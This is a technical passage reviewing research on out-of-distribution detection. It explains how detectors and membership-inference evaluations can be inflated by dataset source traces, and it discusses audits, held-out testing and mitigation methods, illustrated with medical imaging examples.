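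Cutting silence may also remove useful evidence, such as breathing or background noise, so the rise doesn't measure reliance on duration alone. The result from the model that used only duration is more informative. A person could defeat that model by adding a second of silence to a fake recording.

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) then tested existing detectors on 37.9 hours of real and fake speech by politicians and other celebrities, which they collected from outside the competition. The detectors' performance worsened by up to 1,000%. The new recordings differed in speakers, recording conditions and methods of faking speech, so we can't tell from this test how much of the loss came from source traces. Both studies concern classifiers of real and fake speech, so they show that recordings contain traces a model can depend on, but not how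 an OOD score would respond to them.

### Subject and style in text

Text allows a more direct comparison of OOD scores. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish semantic shift from background shift, which changes features such as genre or style that don't determine the label. For a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, going from film reviews to restaurant reviews is a background shift. Both labels still apply, so it is a same-class control.

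A comparison on 14 pairs of text datasets tested scores based on a classifier's confidence, such as MSP, against scores based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. The language-model scores were better at detecting background shifts but worse at detecting semantic shifts.

Classifier confidence and language-model likelihood measure different things. Suppose a classifier and a language model are both trained on film reviews and then given the sentence "The noodles were wonderful." The classifier can be confident because "wonderful" is enough to mark the sentence as positive. The language model would assign "noodles" a low probability, and its score counts every word, including words unrelated to the opinion. As with image likelihoods, much of the score can come from the background.

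Text datasets can carry traces of how they were filtered, even when they come from the same source. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel studied datasets that all came from Common Crawl and had gone through similar processing. Neural networks could identify which dataset a passage came from much more accurately than people could. The datasets differed in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, and the networks could still tell them apart after a language model had rewritten the passages.

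The traces also passed from the datasets into models trained on them. A classifier trained on the original datasets could often identify which one a language model was trained on from text the model generated. This result doesn't show how much the traces affect any particular OOD score.

### The same flaw in membership inference

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports a closely related evaluation problem. A membership-inference score is used to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. This differs from OOD detection, since an ordinary text may not have been in the training set. But researchers evaluate both kinds of score in much the same way, by checking whether they separate one group of examples from another.

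It can be hard to find texts that certainly weren't in a large language model's training data. One solution is to compare texts written after the model's training ended with older texts that it probably saw. The two groups then differ in date as well as in whether the model was trained on them. If an article mentions an event from after the training cutoff, a reader can tell without using the model that the article wasn't in the training data.

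Das and colleagues built simple classifiers that looked for clues in the texts, such as dates and characteristic words, without querying the language model. On eight published test sets, these classifiers beat the best published membership-inference scores. The published methods may still have detected some real signs of membership, but their results on those test sets can't show this, because differences in date or source were enough to do better.

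## Does fitting a detector on OOD examples teach it novelty or datasets?

An OOD detector fitted on OOD examples can look good by recognising the datasets they came from instead of anything common to unfamiliar images, much as a membership-inference method can look good by recognising when a text was written. This could happen when researchers use the examples to choose a constant, such as how strongly ODIN alters each image, or to set weights for several layers, as with MDSEns in the tumour experiment. It could also happen when they train a small model to combine several scores, or train the classifier itself to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images.

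### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little gave an early warning about this in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018). They fitted each detector to separate one dataset from a second, then tested whether it could separate the first from a third. They ran 308 such tests per method, using seven image datasets and artificial noise. For comparison, they ran 46 tests with the same OOD dataset for fitting and testing.

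The simplest detector was a network trained to tell the first two datasets apart. It was almost perfect on new images from those datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% when the OOD images came from a third dataset. Half the test images were ID, so guessing would give 50%. If the network still accepted nearly all the ID images, it flagged only about 36% of the OOD ones.

Shafaei and colleagues found that the usual two-dataset test overstated a method's performance more when the method had more freedom to adapt to the OOD examples. But they measured accuracy at a threshold chosen on the second dataset. A score could rank images from the third dataset just as well and still lose accuracy because the threshold no longer suited them. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have shown whether the ranking itself got worse.

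Even the choice between scores can depend on the dataset. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared scores on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs when they used no OOD examples, and on 11 when they tuned both scores on OOD examples. With only a tenth of the ID training data, it had the higher AUROC on three pairs without tuning and six with tuning.

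They built two toy datasets to show how such reversals happen. In one, the OOD points lie far from all the training data but also far from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray training points. There, MSP gets 100% and the distance gets 32.5%. Someone who picks the score that did best on one OOD dataset has therefore fitted the choice to that dataset, even without tuning any parameters.

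### Training the classifier on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on a large collection of other images as well as the usual training set. The classifier learns to name the class of each training image x and to spread its probabilities evenly on each outlier x′. With C classes, the loss for one image of each kind is

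−log p_y(x) + λ · [ −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′) ]

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and λ, which was 0.5 in the image experiments, sets how much the outliers count. If an outlier gets raw outputs of 3, 1 and 0, the part in square brackets is 1.84. It falls to its minimum of 1.10 when the three probabilities are equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the outliers separate from the test datasets and didn't tune λ for each test dataset. Averaged over several OOD datasets, outlier exposure raised MSP's AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The outliers don't have to resemble the test images. After exposure to natural photographs, a house-number classifier's AUROC for detecting icons such as emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

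Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that also contains CIFAR's own images, which they removed. Because the training images and outliers came from much the same source, the network probably had to use content to tell them apart. With other outliers, it can use easier cues. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new OOD data. In their text experiments, processing the outliers to look more like the training text improved detection. They suggest that without this step, a network may find an easy cue that separates the two collections.

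The variety of the outliers also mattered. Using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped, while the same number of images from the much more varied web collection worked almost as well as a larger sample. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) exposed CIFAR-100 classifiers to SVHN, CIFAR-10 or generated images close to CIFAR-100's classes, then tested them on Tiny-ImageNet. It presents the results as evidence for using the generated images.

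In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues got nearly perfect results with outlier exposure on small benchmarks but poor results on larger ones. They attribute much of the method's earlier success to outliers that lay close to the test images in feature space. They also found it hard to collect outliers that cover the range of images an ImageNet classifier might be given. Images can be close in feature space because they have similar content or because they come from a similar source, so this explanation doesn't show which of the two the network had learned.

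### Holding out a whole dataset

In a preprint, Lee and Kang measured how much of a detector's AUROC depends on having seen the OOD dataset before. They kept the classifiers fixed and fitted only the scores computed from them. The classifiers were 11 public networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs that Lee and Kang trained on CIFAR-100 themselves, three times each. They used five OOD datasets with the ImageNet networks and six with the CIFAR-100 networks.

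They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and did the same with each OOD dataset. For each dataset t, they fitted two detectors:

- The first was fitted on A and the first half of t.
- The second was fitted on A and the first halves of all the *other* OOD datasets.

Both detectors then had to separate B from the second half of t. If w(t) is the first detector's AUROC and h(t) the second's, the inflation is the average of w(t) − h(t) over all the OOD datasets. Neither detector was trained on the test images, so memorising individual images can't explain the gap.

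The table gives the average AUROCs. In every row but the second, the "reported" columns show what a study would report if it had fitted the detector on other images from the test dataset. In the second row, Lee and Kang chose the constant on one designated dataset and tested it on all the datasets. The 13 summary scores include energy and the distance to the nearest class.

| What they fitted | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
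|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, designated dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, each test dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 summary scores, network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
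| All features, network | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appears to gain 9.8 points over the score in the first row, which needs no OOD data. It gains only 2.5 points when the test dataset is held out. So the fit learned something that carries over to other datasets, but about three quarters of the apparent improvement doesn't.

On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector on OOD examples made it worse at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets. Its AUROC was 94.5% on the datasets used for fitting but 74.7% on others, where the unfitted score did about six points better. Its FPR95 was 26% on the datasets used for fitting and 80% on others, compared with 73% for the unfitted score. An engineer who relied on the 26% figure would expect the detector to miss about a quarter of OOD images, but it could miss four fifths of those from an unfamiliar dataset.

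Adding parameters explains little of this. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang fitted detectors with 13 to about 540,000 parameters on the same 13 summary scores. With more parameters, the reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%. Changing the information available to the fit made a much larger difference.

The reported columns mostly come from a generous test, in which the detector is fitted separately for each OOD dataset. The version of the Mahalanobis score that combines layers was fitted this way in 2018, so its AUROC of 98.4% on SVHN may be inflated. But if a study fits one detector on a single OOD dataset and tests it only on others, its reported result is already close to the held-out figure.

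### Why choosing one constant did no harm

The constant in the table balances the distance to the nearest class against the variance of the distances to all classes. Many researchers choose such constants on a dataset that a benchmark sets aside for the purpose. Lee and Kang followed the dataset choices in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark with results for nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet. It designates OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet for CIFAR-100.

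Choosing the constant this way gave an average inflation of −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang conclude that the practice is sound for a single constant. The comparison is imperfect because the designated dataset is also one of the test datasets. More importantly, there was almost no gain to inflate, because the tuned constant hardly changed performance. Compared with no fitting, it raised performance by 0.27 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 0.10 on CIFAR-100.

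A constant with a larger effect might behave differently. Even this one inflated results by 0.52 and 1.53 points when Lee and Kang chose it separately for each test dataset.

### Hiding which class an image resembles

Lee and Kang think detectors recognise an OOD dataset largely by which known classes its images resemble. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and pictures of wolves are at distances of 30, 12 and 45 from these classes. A detector fitted on the wolves could learn that images at a distance of 12 from dogs are OOD. This rule wouldn't help with buses, whose distances might be 45, 30 and 12.

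If we sort each list from smallest to largest, both become 12, 30 and 45. A detector given only the sorted lists can't use the fact that wolves resemble dogs, but it can learn that images at a moderate distance from their nearest class tend to be OOD.

Lee and Kang tested this by fitting one linear detector on the unsorted distances and another on the sorted ones. Both detectors also used a measure of the feature vector's overall size. The results below use all the distances.

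| Distances | ImageNet, held out | ImageNet, inflation | CIFAR-100, held out | CIFAR-100, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 90.1% | 8.3 points | 76.1% | 16.8 points |
| Sorted | 88.9% | 3.1 points | 80.0% | 6.8 points |

The unsorted version had more inflation on all 17 networks. Both versions have the same number of inputs and the same number of parameters, so these can't explain the difference. When Lee and Kang reduced both lists to 13 random combinations of their entries, the gap on ImageNet was even larger, with 11.5 points of inflation for the unsorted version and 2.3 for the sorted one.

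Sorting removes the class names, but it also puts the distance to the nearest class first in the list, and that distance is already a good general OOD score. A linear detector can't pick out the smallest number from an unsorted list, because it gives each class a fixed weight. Some of the difference in inflation may therefore come from giving the sorted version a useful score in advance.

Less inflation doesn't always mean a better detector. On ImageNet, the unsorted version did slightly better on held-out datasets despite its greater inflation. Knowing which classes an image resembled helped there, but much less than the reported figures suggested.

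### A formula for the inflation

Lee and Kang also derived a formula for the inflation of a linear score. They assumed that ID data and every OOD dataset have the same covariance, and that whitening has rescaled the inputs so their standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Let Δ_t be the displacement of OOD dataset t, defined as its average input minus the average ID input.

A linear score multiplies an input x by weights w to get w · x. The average scores for dataset t and the ID data differ by w · Δ_t, and the standard deviation of the scores within each group is ‖w‖, the length of w. The separation, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

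d′ = (w · Δ_t) / ‖w‖

The separation is largest when w points in the same direction as Δ_t. A detector fitted on dataset t learns that direction, so its separation is ‖Δ_t‖, the length of the displacement.

If dataset t is held out, the best the detector can do is use the average displacement of the other datasets, Δ̄. (Larger datasets count for more in this average.) Setting w = Δ̄ gives a separation of

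(Δ̄ · Δ_t) / ‖Δ̄‖ = ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t

where θ_t is the angle between Δ̄ and Δ_t. Subtracting this from ‖Δ_t‖ gives the inflation in standard deviations:

‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

The cosine is 1 when a held-out dataset lies in the same direction as the others, so there is no inflation, and 0 when it lies at right angles to them, in which case the detector can no longer separate that dataset from ID data.

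Lee and Kang compared the 13 summary scores with 13 random directions in feature space. For the summary scores on ImageNet, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine was 0.891, so the formula gives an inflation of 1.61 × (1 − 0.891), or about 0.18. For the random directions, the averages were 0.55 and 0.403, which gives 0.55 × (1 − 0.403), or about 0.33. The random directions separate the datasets less well, but their inflation is larger because the directions in which the OOD datasets lie vary more.

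If the scores follow normal distributions, a separation of d′ gives an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The AUROC then falls from about 87% to 84% for the summary scores, and from 65% to 56% for the random directions.

The measured inflation was 0.17 for the summary scores, close to the prediction, and 0.41 for the random directions, somewhat above the prediction. Across 274 combinations of networks and inputs, the predicted and measured values fell in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.973). The predicted sizes were less accurate, with average measured values between three quarters and five thirds of the predicted ones. The formula describes only linear scores, so it doesn't strictly apply to the fitted networks in the table.

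An engineer can calculate both parts of the formula without fitting and testing a separate detector for each held-out dataset. But calculating the cosine requires at least two OOD datasets, and the engineer can't measure the displacement of a dataset they haven't encountered yet.

### Does low inflation mean the detector has learned novelty?

Lee and Kang's "dataset identity" can include class content as well as source traces. On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features had its largest inflation, 15.1 points, on SSB-hard. SSB-hard is the harder set of new ImageNet-21k classes that Wang and colleagues used, and its images come from much the same source as ImageNet's. A detector fitted on SSB-hard would have few source differences to learn, so it probably gained most of its advantage from the classes. The held-out detector may also have done poorly because it learned to look for new sources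 from the other four datasets, which wouldn't help with SSB-hard.

Low inflation can also hide a dependence on source traces, if the OOD datasets all share the same trace. Suppose a new source shifts every OOD dataset by 2 standard deviations along a trace direction, and each dataset's new classes shift it by 1 in a content direction of its own. With three such datasets, the formula gives:

- A detector fitted on the test dataset has a separation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, or an AUROC of 94%.
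- A detector fitted on the other two datasets has a separation of 1.89, or an AUROC of 91%.

Although the inflation is only about three points, the second detector has learned to detect the new source and nothing about new classes in general. It would get an AUROC of 91% on known classes from the new source, which differ from ID data only in the trace. On a new class from the training source, shifted in yet another content direction, it would get 50%.

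Adding more datasets of this kind would inflate the score further. Their content shifts would average out, so the detector would rely almost entirely on the shared trace, and its AUROC on a held-out dataset would approach 92%.

Fitting on more datasets reduced the inflation in Lee and Kang's experiments. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.9 points with one fitting dataset to 16.8 with five, while the held-out AUROC rose from 67.0% to 76.1%. Adding the last dataset still improved both, so the results depend partly on how many datasets the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 benchmarks supply. A larger and more varied collection might do better, as it did in outlier exposure, which Lee and Kang didn't test. But neither benchmark's OOD data includes known classes from new sources, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning to recognise new classes.

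## How can dependence on the source be tested for and reduced?

A few checks, most of which need no retraining, can show whether an OOD score responds to the source. The test data is a sensible place to start, because a badly prepared test set can produce a high AUROC regardless of what the network has learned.

### An audit in six steps

One test is to crop, resize and compress every dataset with the same code, then recompute the AUROC. If it drops sharply, much of the original result came from differences in how the files were prepared. If it stays high, the images may still carry traces of earlier processing. For example, Saleknia and Sabokrou found traces of the original resolution in uniformly resized images.

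**A same-class control** compares scores on known classes from the training source with scores on the same classes from another source. A high AUROC means the score responds to something other than new classes. That could be traces of the source, but it could also be harder examples or a different mix of the known classes, so it helps to compare one class at a time and check the classifier's accuracy on both sets. An AUROC near 50% is reassuring only if the score also detects new classes from the training source.

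**Methods that use no class information can show whether the test sets differ in other ways.** Examples are an image's smoothness, its intensity histogram, and the same OOD score on a network with random weights. If one of these separates the test sets, a high AUROC on those sets isn't evidence that the trained network recognises new classes. The trained network may still be using something other than the difference that method picked up. On chest scans from new scanners, for instance, the histogram separated the sets almost perfectly while MSP was at chance. If all of these methods fail, the datasets could still differ in ways the methods don't measure.

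One test is to freeze the network and train a linear classifier to predict the source from its features, separately within each class. Pooling the classes can make the classifier's accuracy too high, because a hospital with many pneumonia patients is easy to identify by recognising pneumonia. It can also make the accuracy too low. Suppose a feature is 1 for healthy patients at hospital A and −1 for those at hospital B, and the reverse for pneumonia patients. With equal numbers in all four groups, the feature alone predicts the hospital no better than chance when the classes are pooled, but perfectly within either class.

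High accuracy on this check shows that the features contain information about the source. It doesn't prove that the OOD score depends on that information, because the linear classifier may rely on a direction in feature space that doesn't affect the score.

**Changing one trace while keeping the content fixed** tests whether the score depends on that trace. For example, a tester can recompress the ID test images with the new source's JPEG setting and score them again. Each copy shows the same thing as its original, so a consistent change in the score must come from the recompression. If the score doesn't change, it is insensitive to that trace at that strength, but it may respond to other traces. Software can't fully imitate a different scanner, so the closest equivalent for scanners is to scan the same people on both machines.

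**Holding out whole datasets** is a test for scores that were fitted, or had a constant chosen, on OOD examples. A large drop in performance on a held-out dataset means the fit learned something particular to the other datasets, which may be their classes or their sources. A small drop doesn't rule out a source trace that all the OOD datasets share.

### A hypothetical example with two hospitals

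Suppose developers train a chest X-ray classifier to distinguish healthy lungs from pneumonia, using only images from hospital A. They compute two OOD scores from the same features, a distance score and an output score, and test both scores on images from hospitals A and B, with tuberculosis as the new class. The numbers in this example are invented. The scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and each AUROC compares one group with known-class test images from A.

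| Test images | Distance score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, hospital A | 50% | 50% |
| Known classes, hospital B | 92% | 58% |
| Tuberculosis, hospital A | 64% | 80% |
| Tuberculosis, hospital B | 96% | 86% |

The usual benchmark reports only the bottom row, where the distance score does better. But that score is poor at finding tuberculosis among A's patients, and would be just as poor among B's, because tuberculosis raises it by only half a standard deviation at both hospitals.

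When the threshold for each score is set to accept 95% of A's known-class images, the distance score rejects 64% of B's known-class images and detects 13% of the tuberculosis cases at A. The output score rejects 9% and detects 33%.

The developers then find that, within each class, a linear classifier can predict the hospital from the features with 97% accuracy. This doesn't help them decide which score has the problem, because both scores use those features.

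An intervention does help. Hospital B compresses its X-rays before exporting them, so the developers compress A's images in the same way. The distance score rises by 0.8 standard deviations and separates the compressed images from the originals with an AUROC of 71%. The output score barely changes, rising by 0.05 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 51%. Known-class images from B had distance scores 2 standard deviations above A's, so compression probably explains less than half of that gap. The scanner and differences between the patients could explain the rest.

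### Making the network less sensitive

Stojnić and colleagues tested two ways to reduce source traces in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. One added colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the random alterations already used in training. Blur alone weakened traces of file processing but had little effect on camera traces, while the combination weakened both.

The other method adds a linear layer to an already trained network. The researchers recompress ImageNet images with known JPEG settings and train a classifier to predict the setting from the layer's output. They then freeze the classifier and adjust the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The adjustment also pushes apart the features of images that share a JPEG setting, and penalises large departures from the original features. They repeat the training and the adjustment ten times.

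The first three columns of results show how often a new linear classifier correctly identified each trace. The last column shows how often a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the correct ImageNet class.

| Method | JPEG setting | Resizing | Camera manufacturer | ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 78.2% |
| Extra alterations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 77.3% |
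| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 76.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

The layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also weakened traces of resizing and camera manufacturer. This fits the group's earlier finding that a shortcut based on compression makes a network more sensitive to other traces. The traces also interfered less with class predictions. One test gives either the correct class or the wrong classes the same JPEG setting as the test image, and the accuracy gap between these two cases fell from 2.7 points to 0.3 with both methods.

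In this table, the methods lowered class accuracy by between 0.9 and 1.7 points, although Stojnić and colleagues describe them as preserving performance. But the extra alterations raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R's artwork and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Colour changes could be more harmful in medicine, where the colour of a stain or a skin lesion may be evidence for the diagnosis.

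None of these figures measures an OOD score, and the linear layer may not help the Mahalanobis distance. If the layer is invertible, recalculating the class means and covariance from its output leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged. In the earlier worked example, a new source shifted the trace by 0.5, where the training data had a standard deviation of 0.1. A layer that shrinks this direction tenfold reduces these to 0.05 and 0.01, so the shift is still five standard deviations. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't divide by the variance, so the layer could help there.

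### Training on several sources

Training data from several scanners or hospitals increase the variance along the trace and give a network examples in which the source changes but the class doesn't. The best evidence that this works comes from an artificial case, in which randomly mixing 22 JPEG settings within every ImageNet class removed nearly all information about the setting from the features.

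Training on several sources can make OOD detection worse if source is correlated with class. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detection became much worse as irrelevant features became more strongly correlated with the training labels. They tested this partly on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pictured against water or land backgrounds. A network that relies on the background may confidently classify a boat on water as a waterbird. This error is the opposite of a false alarm, in which a known class is flagged as OOD because the image comes from a new source.

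They also tried five algorithms designed to help models generalise across several training environments, treating each background as an environment. With the energy score, these algorithms gave AUROCs between 81.1% and 82.9%, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training.

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer an explanation. If each environment contains only one background, learning to classify birds well in one environment doesn't restrict what the network does in the other. Some of the algorithms instead remove information about the background from the features, which can also remove information about the bird when most waterbirds are on water.

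For hospital data, this suggests collecting examples of every class from every hospital, preferably in similar proportions. That can be expensive, and it is impossible for a disease that only one hospital treats.

### Harmonising scans

Harmonisation adjusts data from different sites to make them more alike, for example by shifting and rescaling each site's measurements to a common average and spread. According to Saleknia and Sabokrou, Wachinger and colleagues found that harmonising brain scans made the datasets harder to tell apart while preserving biological variation. That is encouraging, but a drop in dataset-classification accuracy doesn't show how an OOD score would change.

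The main risk of matching averages across hospitals is removing real differences between patients. Suppose a brain structure averages 3.5 ml at one hospital and 3.2 ml at another, entirely because the second hospital's patients are older. Matching the averages would add 0.3 ml to every scan from the second hospital and hide some of the shrinkage a doctor is looking for. Correcting for age avoids this mistake, but only if someone has recorded their ages. A new hospital also has to supply enough scans to estimate the correction, so the method can't be applied to its first patient.

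### Training against a known nuisance

Zhang and Ranganath start from a nuisance z that someone has identified in advance, such as the background or the hospital. They give each training example with class y the weight

weight = p(y) / p(y|z)

Suppose hospital A supplies 70 pneumonia patients and 30 healthy ones, and hospital B supplies 30 and 70. Half of all patients have pneumonia, so a pneumonia patient from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and a healthy patient from A gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 50, so knowing the hospital no longer helps predict the disease.

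On Waterbirds, this weighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9% for new objects on familiar backgrounds. The standard errors were about 1.6 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Zhang and Ranganath found that scores that depend only on the class outputs did at least as well as before on images with unfamiliar backgrounds.

Weighting alone doesn't stop the features from encoding the nuisance, so for the Mahalanobis distance they add a penalty to the training loss:

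λ · I(z; h, y)

Here I is the mutual information between the nuisance and the features h and class y taken together, and it is zero only if the two jointly reveal nothing about the nuisance. Training to reduce I usually improved Mahalanobis results, but not on coloured digits, and results varied widely on face photographs where the nuisance and class were strongly associated. With λ = 1, the features still contained some information about the nuisance.

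The method doesn't always need exact labels for the nuisance. On Waterbirds, the outer border of each picture worked about as well as the background label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) similarly uses the parts of an X-ray outside the lungs when training a pneumonia model.

But someone still has to decide what counts as a nuisance. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that the training data alone can't determine this. Suppose shape and background predict the label equally well in training, but only one of them will keep working on new data. The training data are identical whichever one it is, so an algorithm that picks the right cue in one case picks the wrong cue in the other. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a method for unknown nuisances that adjusts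 the typical features of each class after training, without extra data. By the same argument, any such method must assume something about which cues are spurious.

Weighting also can't supply missing examples. If every pneumonia patient comes from A and every healthy patient from B, there are no healthy patients from A to weight. The penalty also slows training, because Zhang and Ranganath update a second model after every training step of the classifier. Once training ends, the classifier runs at its normal speed.

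None of their Waterbirds results is a same-class control, which would test whether a score accepts a known bird on a new background. The results show only that a score got better at detecting new objects on familiar backgrounds.

### Adapting the detector during use

DART (Lee et al., 2026) keeps running averages of ID and OOD features and updates them as test images arrive, without changing the classifier. It uses MSP to split the first batch into the two groups. Both averages can then adjust if the weather or camera changes.

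To test this, Lee and colleagues applied the same 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures and OOD pictures. DART had an average AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for ODIN and 72.8% for MSP. Most scores that use information from the training set did worse than MSP. Several fell below chance, including nearest neighbours at 37.8%, ViM at 30.3% and a single-layer Mahalanobis distance at 26.3%. On those scores, damaged ImageNet pictures tended to look less familiar than damaged OOD pictures.

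DART adds very little computation, but it needs enough OOD images to form the second average. In a test with iNaturalist, its AUROC was 96.5% when half the images were OOD and 70.3% when a tenth were. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly raised the 70.3% to 96.2%, but balancing the batches requires knowing which images are OOD. Mixing all five OOD datasets lowered the AUROC to 68.1%.

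The most serious failure occurred when the ImageNet pictures were severely damaged and the OOD pictures were less damaged. The AUROC fell below 0.4%, an almost complete reversal. Lee and colleagues consider such a difference unlikely because images from one place usually share the same conditions. But a hospital could easily receive poor scans of known diseases from a new machine alongside clear scans of a new disease from the old one. And if a stream contained only known diseases from two machines, the averages might come to represent the machines.

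### Separate scores for source and class

The main objection to removing source information is that it may hide shifts on which the classifier fails. One network's nodule-detection score fell from 0.73 to 0.34 on scans from new CT scanners, and an out-of-distribution detector that ignored the scanner could have accepted those scans without warning. Source traces can also be useful. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were noticeably better at recognising AI-generated pictures than a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, which averaged 57.3%.

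One approach is to report two scores, one for a change of source and one for a new class. Jaziri and colleagues showed that a single score can't measure both, so they built DISC, a method that describes each image with many measurements. DISC adds different amounts of noise to the image, removes the noise with a generative model, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel values, structure, texture and other properties.

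They then trained a small network to classify the kind of OOD data from these measurements. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the kinds included flipped images, images with blacked-out pixels, butterflies and handwritten digits.

| What the small network received | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| All the ordinary scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
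| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining ordinary scores worked nearly as well as DISC, so several scores that take little compute may sometimes be enough. On ImageNet, DISC was much better, but it has to run the generative model at several noise levels for every image.

This is limited evidence for separating source from class. Jaziri and colleagues treat each dataset and each kind of damage as its own category, so the small network may partly be classifying datasets. It also learned from labelled examples of every category, which an engineer won't have for an unfamiliar disease or a future scanner. Long and colleagues' separate distances for subject and style are closer to the two scores proposed here, but their style measure seems to have missed the traces left by an image generator.

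New sources and new classes also need different tests. A new scanner affects every image it produces, so engineers can look for it in groups of images. In the two-hospital example, the output score is on average only 0.3 standard deviations higher for B's known-class images, which is too little to identify the source of one X-ray. But the average of 100 X-rays has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the same shift is three standard errors. A new disease may appear in only one patient, and a group average would probably miss it.

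When a group test detects a new source, doctors can label a sample of images from that source to check whether the classifier still works. If the classifier gets 176 of 200 right, its accuracy is 88%, give or take about 4.5 points. The hospital can then decide whether to use the classifier on that scanner, and reserve the class score for finding individual patients with an unfamiliar disease.
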